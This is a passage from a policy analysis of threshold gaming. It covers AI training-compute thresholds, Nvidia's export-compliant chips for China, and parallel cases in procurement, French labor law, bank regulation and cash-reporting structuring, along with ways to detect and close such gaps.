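His simulation also extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters. The largest published run of the kind he studied, Covenant-72B in 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. It matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, which is good evidence that the method works but not yet that it works at the frontier.

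Splitting a training run across sites to hide its compute is a bigger threat to future rules than to present ones. Executive Order 14110 required companies that hosted very large computing clusters to report them, but it has been revoked. Regulators still rely on developers' own compute figures, so a company willing to lie today could train in one building and avoid the extra cost of using several.

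If governments required registration, Rahman thinks the best protection would be a registry of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers, and limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. He thinks capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would probably fail.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the clearest real example of a strong model below the thresholds. DeepSeek reported that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25, more than eleven times as much, yet V3 matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published.

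Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives the reported figure. If all 671 billion had been active, the same training would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek then used three of the routes described above. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems at length, so R1 also uses more compute when answering. It also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from models by Meta and Alibaba. To reach the EU threshold, R1 would have needed about 6.7 × 10^24 operations of further training, twice as many as V3's own training used.

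Pistillo and Villalobos's fixes include a lower threshold of 10^24 for distilled models, which would cover DeepSeek's V3 only if V3 had learned from another model's outputs. A regulator would have to establish whether it had from training records.

Nothing in the public record shows that DeepSeek designed V3 to avoid a law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, and a company trying only to stay under 10^25 FLOP could have used three times as much compute as V3 did. US export limits on AI chips are a more likely reason for using less compute.

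### Thrift and intent

Hyperdimensional's April 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains why compute is an unusual thing to regulate. Companies generally want to grow, so avoiding a rule based on company size means giving up something they want. Compute is a cost that companies would try to cut even without a threshold, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

Developers might use less training compute to save money or to stay below a threshold, so a model below the threshold is weak evidence of either motive. Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques developers could use, but don't identify any company that has used them to avoid regulation.

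A developer that paid extra to stay below the threshold would be better evidence. Suppose an ordinary run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations costs $8.4 million, and another method reaches the same ability with 9 × 10^24. If the second method costs $6 million, the saving explains the choice. If extra engineering raises its cost to $10 million, avoiding regulation becomes a plausible motive, though the developer might also expect to reuse the method later.

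A regulator can fix the rule without proving that a developer meant to evade it. If a model trained with little counted compute can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it is just as dangerous whether its developer meant to evade the rule or only to save money. Intent matters for setting penalties and for judging whether a developer that finds one gap will look for another.

Hyperdimensional concluded that governments should stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, although they might keep reporting requirements for the very largest runs. One of its reasons was that advanced AI had not yet caused obvious harm. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that argument, but the argument about incentives still holds.

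### The largest runs still lead

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the largest training runs still produce the strongest models, because the companies with the most chips can also use the savings described above. If a new technique makes training ten times more efficient, a company that uses 10^27 operations gets a model that would once have taken 10^28, and a company that uses 10^25 gets one that would once have taken 10^26, so the hundredfold gap between them remains. Distillation also requires someone to have trained a strong teacher model first.

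*Beyond Training* argues that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier. This is right in the strict sense, since V3 and Llama 3.1 had similar results with very different amounts of compute. The link between compute and ability has also weakened over time. Rahman lists estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. That is only about three times as much compute for a much more capable model released more than two years later. But it is still reasonable to expect that a company with far more compute will usually have the better model at any given time.

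That is enough to justify using compute to find the leading developers. It is much weaker evidence about whether models below the threshold are safe, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, all faster than the halving every nine months used earlier. At the fastest rate, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in about 14 months, compared with five years at the earlier rate.

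## AI chips designed to fit under US export limits

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed chips for China that fit under US export limits. After the United States set the limits in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links to other chips. After the limits changed in October 2023, it designed the H20. These chips are much stronger evidence of intent to avoid a rule than a small AI model is, since a developer may train a small model just to save money. A company doesn't save on engineering by making a weaker version of its best product for one country, so the purpose of these chips is clear without statistical evidence such as bunching.

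### What the limits measure

**Total processing performance**, or TPP, is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Heim and Koessler's figure for how much computation Nvidia's A100 does in a week implies a TPP of about 5,000.

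**Chip-to-chip bandwidth** is how much data a chip can exchange with other chips per second. It matters because large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

**Performance density** is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It shows how much processing a maker has packed into the silicon.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits. The table shows how they changed and what Nvidia sold in response.

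| Rule | Limit | Nvidia's chip | What it gave up | What it kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | License needed if bandwidth is at least 600 GB/s **and** TPP is at least 4,800 | A800, H800 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Processing power |
| October 2023 | License needed if TPP is at least 4,800, **or** at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92; a lower tier needs a license or advance notice | H20 | Processing power | Memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip bandwidth |
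| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if TPP is under 21,000 and memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s | H200 | Nothing, since it is a standard product | Everything |

### The first limit and the word "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met both conditions in the first row. The bureau would normally refuse that license. A chip with a bandwidth of 599 GB/s was outside the entry, however much processing power it had.

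When a rule joins two conditions with "and", a designer can escape it by giving up whichever property is cheaper to lose. For training, that was bandwidth. The time for one training step is roughly

t = W/p + D/b

where W is the calculation each chip has to do, p is its processing speed, D is the data it has to exchange and b is its bandwidth. (Chips can do some of both at once, which makes bandwidth matter less.) Suppose calculation takes 0.8 seconds and exchanging data takes 0.2. Halving the bandwidth raises the total from 1 second to 1.2, while halving the processing speed raises it to 1.8. Engineers can recover part of the lost 0.2 seconds by sending less data, but they can't do much about missing processing power.

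The H800 was good enough to train DeepSeek's V3, a model close to the best of its day. But V3 needed little compute mainly because of its design, so it isn't evidence that the H800 was as good as an unrestricted chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached a similar view of such chips before V3 existed. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The first limit applied from October 21, 2022, until its replacement took effect on November 17, 2023. For those almost 13 months, a chip of any power fell outside the entry if its link was slow enough.

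### The second limit

The 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth limit and added one on performance density. Under a limit on TPP alone, buyers could get the same total by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as the Bureau of Industry and Security put it. Six chips with a TPP of 2,500 each add up to 15,000, although none reaches the 4,800 limit. If each has an area of 300 square millimeters, its performance density is 8.3, so the new rule covers all six.

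The rule has two tiers for data-center chips. Those in the upper tier need a license. Those in the lower tier can go to China if the exporter notifies the bureau first and it raises no objection within 25 days. Combining the two tiers gives the space that was left for a chip needing neither:

| TPP | Density allowed without a license or notice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1,600 | Any |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 |
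| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | None |

A designer who wants the most processing power on one ordinary-sized chip will aim just under both limits in the second row. At a TPP of 2,390, the chip needs an area of at least 747 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2. That is a large and expensive chip for its performance, since the same area at a density of 5.9 would give a TPP of about 4,400. The third row is hardly practical, because a chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimeters.

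The first redesign had kept the processing power that the rule was supposed to withhold, but the second limit made Nvidia give the H20 far less of it. Buyers could still combine many weak chips, and the first row of the table doesn't limit how many, but each extra chip adds expense, electricity use and time spent exchanging data.

The rule also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", so that the limits don't cover consumer graphics cards. The exemption depends partly on how the seller describes the product, and a buyer can still put such cards in a data center.

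### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The 2022 rule explicitly did not count transfers to and from that memory in its bandwidth figure. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 fast memory, which made it much better at running trained models than its processing power suggests.

To produce one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, stored in two bytes each, on a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

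- The chip reads 80 GB per token, so it can produce at most 50 tokens per second for one user.
- Each parameter takes about two operations, so 50 tokens take 4 trillion operations per second.
- The chip can do about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it uses less than 3 percent of its processing power.

Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the speed for this user, but more processing power would have no effect. A company can use the chip more fully by answering several users with one pass through the parameters, but processing power becomes the limit only at about 37 users at a time.

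Training speed, unlike the speed of running a model, is usually limited by processing power, because the chip processes thousands of tokens in each pass. The 2023 limit was aimed at training and worked fairly well for that purpose. But developers now get more of a model's ability from extra computing when the model is used, so a chip that is weak at training but strong at running models is more valuable than it seemed when the bureau chose its measures.

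### Evasion or compliance

The 2023 rule refers to such responses as "technical workarounds", and the bureau said it changed the limits to prevent them. Nvidia maintains that a chip below the limit is legal to sell.

Nvidia is right about the law, because a numerical limit loses its legal certainty if officials can object to a chip for being just below the number. The bureau had also deliberately left some chip sales legal. It described the 2022 controls as a "calibrated approach" that avoided undue interference with commercial trade.

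A lawful product can still be a case of threshold gaming, which only requires a change made to get below a line without reducing the harm the line is meant to limit. The A800 and H800 fit this definition closely, because Nvidia changed the property named in the rule and the chips kept most of their ability to train large models. The H20 fits only in part, because Nvidia reduced its training ability, as the government wanted, and kept an ability the government hadn't restricted.

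Officials could have made the first redesign harder by requiring a license for a chip that met either condition instead of both. That rule would also have covered many networking chips, which move a lot of data but do little calculation. A TPP limit with no bandwidth condition would have covered the H800 but not those networking chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

In 2025 the government restricted the H20, then allowed sales to resume. The next January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is almost nine times the 2,400 limit that shaped the H20. It also caps memory bandwidth, which closes the gap in the earlier measures, but the cap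 is high enough to include the H200.

An exporter has to meet several conditions before the bureau will consider an application on these terms:

- The chip is commercially available in the United States, and exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments to China and Macau are at most half of the shipments to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.
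- The buyer screens its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant lists remote users from China and seven other places.

The second condition limits shipments to China to half of American shipments, which changes the incentive to redesign. If Nvidia ships a million units of a chip to American customers, it can apply to send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China has no American shipments, so it can no longer get this treatment if it needs a license, though a chip weak enough to fall outside the 2023 limits doesn't need it. Applicants also have to explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

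This policy gives up much of the purpose of the earlier limits in the hope of keeping Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers while giving American buyers priority. It is also less predictable than a fixed numerical limit, because an exporter can meet every condition and still be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 more applications a year.

### Renting instead of buying

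The export limits apply to shipping chips, so a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore and train a model on them without importing anything. Those chips don't need a redesign to fit under the limits.

A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it was "also concerned" and was still considering how to respond. It did act that year on a related problem. After learning that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, it required a license for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

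In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration, and some companies wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. This raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced chips through operations in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the requirement still applied. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule didn't affect the requirement because the requirement came first.

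That dealt with buying. Renting on a large scale remained possible until November 2026, three years after the bureau had said it was concerned.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the center will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

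"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike the earlier limits, this one adds chips together. About 2,400 chips like the A100 would reach it, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each. The total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among connected buildings.

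By a rough calculation, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips below the 12 million TPP line to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations would take 51 days at that speed, or about five months if the chips ran at a third of their maximum. At the slower speed, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 15 months. A model near the 2026 frontier, which needs perhaps a hundred times the EU figure, would be far out of reach.

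The limit restricts training models more than running them. A training run needs its chips connected, but a company answering users' questions can put copies of the same model in separate places. Three unconnected data centers, each supplying 11 million TPP, would provide 33 million without any of them reaching the 12 million limit. Morrison Foerster gives operators with several sites the ordinary legal advice to check whether regulators would add the sites together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. But an operator that cut the links between two sites only to get each below 12 million would be using the same method as the A800, which met an earlier limit by reducing the speed of connections between chips.

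The rule also covers only chips that exceed the 2023 limits, so it doesn't apply to a data center full of weaker chips. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. It does cover later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a license before switching enough of them to Chinese customers.

The bureau separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to deal with smuggling and resale. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption favors American cloud companies over local ones.

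### What the limits cost

The 2022 limit took the strongest chips of the time off the Chinese market in their original form, but the H800 soon replaced much of what China had lost. The 2023 limit meaningfully reduced the training power available to Chinese developers and kept Nvidia from selling them a better product. The controls also burdened other companies. One commenter estimated that exporters had to check tens of millions of items, and another expected foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security shared the concern that unilateral controls put a country's own companies at a disadvantage, but it refused to narrow the rules for foreign-made goods.

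When companies asked for more time to prepare, the bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Chinese companies could buy H800s throughout the long gap between limits, which had a similar effect.

The effect of the November rule isn't visible yet. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a license to continue, and the public can comment until January 19. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau also makes "contestable" statements about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal. The government may dispute how operators read the old wording if they relied on it, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips.

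## Thresholds in banking, employment and cash reporting

The purpose of Nvidia's chips for China was plain from their design. Most responses to a threshold leave no such evidence, so economists look for them by comparing the number of cases on each side of the line. Government purchasing, labor law, banking and cash reporting have long records of how people behave near thresholds, and legislators in these fields have tried several ways to fix the problems.

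### How to measure bunching

To measure bunching, a researcher sorts cases by size into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold. Extending the curve across the threshold gives the number of cases each bin would hold if nobody responded to the rule. The excess mass is

B = the sum of (nⱼ − eⱼ) over the bins just below the threshold

where nⱼ is the actual count in bin j and eⱼ is the expected count. Dividing B by the average expected count gives b, which allows comparisons between thresholds. The method began in research on taxes and has since spread to social insurance, education and regulation, according to a review by Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*.

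Suppose a government requires an open tender for contracts above $100,000.

| Contract value | Expected | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $94,000–96,000 | 96 | 120 |
| $96,000–98,000 | 94 | 160 |
| $98,000–100,000 | 92 | 290 |
| $100,000–102,000 | 90 | 30 |
| $102,000–104,000 | 88 | 55 |
| $104,000–106,000 | 86 | 80 |

The three bins below the threshold hold 570 contracts instead of 282, so B is 288 and b is about 3.1. The three bins above it are missing only 99 contracts, about a third of the excess. Some of the rest may come from splitting. If a buyer splits a $190,000 purchase into two of $95,000, two contracts appear below the threshold and one disappears from far above it.

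A spike just below a threshold can also have an innocent cause, since people like round numbers. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, separated the two explanations using public purchases in Colombia, where each agency's thresholds depend on its budget and rise every January with the minimum wage, so they move relative to round numbers. They found 49,631 excess purchases just below the lower of two thresholds, which was 86 percent of all purchases within 5 percent below it. The spike moved with the threshold and disappeared when they repeated the test at the previous year's figure. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value above that threshold, showed no spike.

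Purchases that bunched below the higher threshold, which triggers a full tender, attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it (3.5 against 7.0) and won discounts of 4.6 percent instead of 8.7. Colombian law also lets an agency enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46 percent of the bunched purchases ended up above the threshold. Counting later additions toward the threshold would close that loophole. Chile abolished one of its purchasing thresholds in 2024, and the bunching at that threshold stopped.

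### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm takes on new duties at 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan and costlier rules for collective dismissals. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used the sizes firms chose to estimate what these duties cost.

In most countries the number of firms falls with size along a power law, a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In French tax data from 1995 to 2007, the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above it. From about 59 employees it resumes with the same slope but at a lower level. The size of that drop gives the cost of the duties as an equivalent tax on labor:

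T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here T is the fraction of the expected firms that remain above the valley, τ is the multiplier on labor costs, β is the slope of the power law (about 1.8) and θ measures how strongly output rises with staff (0.8 in the main estimate). The estimated tax is 2.3 percent, so T is 1.023 to the power of −4, or about 0.91. A fairly small cost per worker therefore removes about 9 percent of the expected firms at every size above the valley.

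Garicano and his coauthors estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained from cheaper labor. The calculation leaves out wider benefits, such as fewer accidents.

Much of the bulge came from firms under-reporting their headcount on tax forms, where nobody checks the number or penalizes a wrong one. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold.

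Under-reporting worked because unions and employees relied on the declared figure, which was often the only public one. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size passed 49. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as others.

Garicano and colleagues' cost estimate rests mainly on the lower level of the line above the valley rather than on the spike, so they got similar results from payroll data. They had considered misreporting and thought it a minor factor, partly because investment per worker and hours worked also rose just below the threshold. But *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a later study for the government policy institute France Stratégie, found no unusual use of capital between 30 and 50 employees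 and no spike in payroll data. It did find about 4,370 more firms than expected between 30 and 49 employees. If they had all grown past the threshold, France would have had 13 to 15 percent more firms with at least 50 employees. The threshold probably does discourage some growth, but 3.4 percent of GDP looks too high.

The 2019 PACTE law was meant to soften the threshold. Since January 2020, many of the duties have applied only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row, and one full year below 50 restarts the count. In tax returns, the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to firms declaring 48 or 49 rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.52 in 2022. But the ratio had already reached 0.45 before the law took effect, and the excess of firms with between 30 and 49 employees in payroll data was no smaller in 2022 than in 2018. The law may have led some firms to report their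 size more honestly in tax returns, but there is no sign yet that it has led firms to grow.

France also counts the staff of closely linked companies together when a court or an agreement recognizes them as one unit. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms near 50 employees were splitting into subsidiaries, and suggest this rule as one reason. A 2024 Sénat bill, the *Proposition de loi tendant à relever de 50 à 100 salariés*, would move several of the duties to 100 employees. It would free firms with 50 to 99 employees from those duties, but firms with 99 would then have the same incentive not to grow.

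Askenazy and his coauthors propose a simpler repair, which is for the government to enforce the rules using the payroll data it already has.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Until 2018, US law imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. That year Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted lighter requirements for most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

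Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, well above the old threshold and below the new one. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the limit on federal insurance, and in March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The bank's collapse was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*.

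The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was and not acting firmly enough on the problems they found. It also blamed the looser rules and a shift toward less assertive supervision. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review found that the 2018 law and the changes that followed had lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. It concluded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

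The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, accepted the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejected the criticism of the 2018 law. It blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. Michael Barr, who led the review, was also partly judging a predecessor. KQED reports that he had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog called the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting and most nebulous in the review.

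Interest rates rose for every bank and very few failed, so rising rates can't be the whole explanation. But the dissent has a point about stress tests, one of the standards the changes relaxed. The Federal Reserve's scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall, so an earlier test might well have missed this problem. Stricter liquidity rules would have helped more, because they make a bank hold assets it can sell quickly when customers withdraw their money.

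Nothing suggests that the bank kept its assets below $250 billion to avoid regulation. It had roughly tripled in size in two years, and the threshold had risen above its size. Total assets were also a poor measure of the bank's fragility, which came from its fast growth and its many uninsured depositors. A rule based on growth or on the share of uninsured deposits would have singled it out earlier.

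Accumulation was a problem here too. Signature Bank and First Republic, both also below $250 billion, failed the same spring. Together the three banks had nearly $550 billion in assets, more than twice the threshold.

### Cash reports and structuring

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which helps investigators trace criminal money. Anyone who wants to avoid a report can divide the cash into smaller deposits. The law defends against this in two different ways.

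Klasing Associates, a tax law firm, explains that a bank must combine cash transactions when it knows they involve the same person on the same business day. Three deposits of $9,000 on a Monday count as $27,000, so the bank must file a report. If the customer spreads them over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the bank doesn't have to file one.

The other is the offence of structuring, which covers the second case. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids splitting up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report. Splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime even if the money is legal, and the government can seize the cash.

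It is hard to tell from a bank statement why someone made a deposit. Suppose a shop's insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash, so the owner goes to the bank whenever the till reaches $9,000. Her deposits look just like a launderer's. A 2017 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used structuring law mainly against people who had earned their money legally. The auditors examined more than 300 investigations and found 21 in which the IRS had compromised people's rights, according to Tax Controversy 360. Wood LLP reports that owners had given reasonable explanations for their deposits in 54 cases, and that in most of these the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had looked into the explanation.

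The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money in structuring cases except in exceptional circumstances. In 2016 it began inviting about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. Money Laundering News (2017) describes a bill, backed by members of both parties, to restrict these seizures by law, and Congress enacted such limits in 2019.

Inflation has also lowered the real value of the $10,000 threshold. In 1970, that sum bought what more than $80,000 buys now, so a report that was once reserved for unusually large amounts of cash now covers the sale of a used car. As a result, more honest people handle amounts close enough to the threshold to look suspicious.

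Adding up related deposits also takes work, because the bank has to recognize them, but it doesn't require anyone to guess a motive. The structuring offence covers more kinds of avoidance, but mistakes in applying it do more harm, partly because the penalty is severe. If splitting deposits had only led the bank to file the missing report, the shop owner would have lost very little.

### Whether the test would work on AI training compute

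Critics whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote argue that a compute threshold encourages companies to keep models under it without making them less dangerous. If companies do this in the EU, unusually many models should be trained with just under 10^25 operations.

The Colombian study matched more than 512,000 purchases to their thresholds. For AI, Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of models that appeared to be above 10^25 in early 2025 at around 20. If nobody is avoiding the rule, the approximate formula given earlier, with the same 15 percent share for the largest run, implies about 1.5 new models a year between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Random variation would produce four or more in about 7 percent of years and five or more in about 2 percent, so a researcher using the usual 5 percent standard would need to see five. If avoidance doubled the expected number to three, five or more would appear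 in only about 18 percent of years. Pooling three years would raise the chance of detection to about half.

Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, sets out the limits more generally. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the order of

√((γ + d)/(n × d²)) + d^s

where n is the number of cases, d is the strength of the incentive, γ is the share of cases that would sit exactly at the threshold anyway, and s describes how smooth the expected distribution is. With 20 models instead of 512,000 purchases, the first term is about 160 times as large, other things being equal. The second term doesn't shrink with more data at all, because nobody can observe what the distribution near the threshold would have been without the rule. The standard method can also be falsely precise. If no cases bunch, its confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which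 looks like proof that nobody responds. Huang's theorem is about thresholds where a rate changes, such as a tax bracket, but a shortage of cases would cause the same difficulty at a compute threshold.

Outsiders also can't estimate the size of an undisclosed training run nearly as precisely as the Colombian study's 1 percent bins would require. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed during training, and estimates the length of a run from other models when the developer hasn't published it. If an outsider used the same 40 percent to estimate a run at 10^25 operations, but the chips actually ran at between 30 and 50 percent, the run could have used anywhere from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

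Some estimates are much rougher. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) calculates the carbon emissions from training more than 5,000 models. For the models with the least information, it infers the number of operations from their size, and it puts the error in the emissions estimates at 90 to 150 percent. That range also reflects uncertainty about hardware and data centers, so the error in compute alone would be smaller. Developers may also count operations differently, since *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods of measuring them are unclear for some types of system.

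Errors like these would hide bunching even if it were common. When Garicano and colleagues raised the measurement error in their model of French firms to a typical factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the effect of the threshold became almost impossible to see on a graph.

Regulators could get better training compute figures from developers. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU generally have to document their training compute and show it to the AI Office on request, even for models below the threshold. But developers would be reporting these figures themselves, as French firms do on their tax forms. A spike just below 10^25 might then mean that companies were training smaller models, or only that they were choosing favorable estimates within the 30 percent error that the European Commission allows.

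The French research also offers a test that works better with few cases. Askenazy and his coauthors compared each firm's declarations with an independent record of that firm. A regulator could compare a developer's declared compute with the chip-hours that a cloud provider billed for the run. If developers' figures were too low by 5 percent on average, but by 25 percent whenever the true total was slightly above 10^25, that pattern would be suspicious even among a dozen models. The test would detect false reporting but not a real decision to train a smaller model. It would also be harder to apply to companies that own their data centers, because no outside supplier bills them by the hour.

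A change in the threshold would give researchers another chance to detect deliberate avoidance. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, and several companies that had been training models at 9 × 10^24 moved to 9 × 10^25 within a year, the move would be hard to explain by cost alone. The Colombian researchers relied on the same idea, using a threshold that changed every January. In AI, each model would need its own explanation, and investigators would probably learn more from a company's planning documents than from counting models.

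An anti-avoidance rule modeled on structuring law would require regulators to establish why a developer cut its training compute, which is difficult because developers also do this to save money. Adding up related training runs, as the EU already does for one provider's work on the same model, avoids that question. If legislators also wanted a purpose test, the safest consequence would be to treat the model as above the threshold. A developer the regulator had misjudged would then have to evaluate and report on its model but wouldn't face a penalty.
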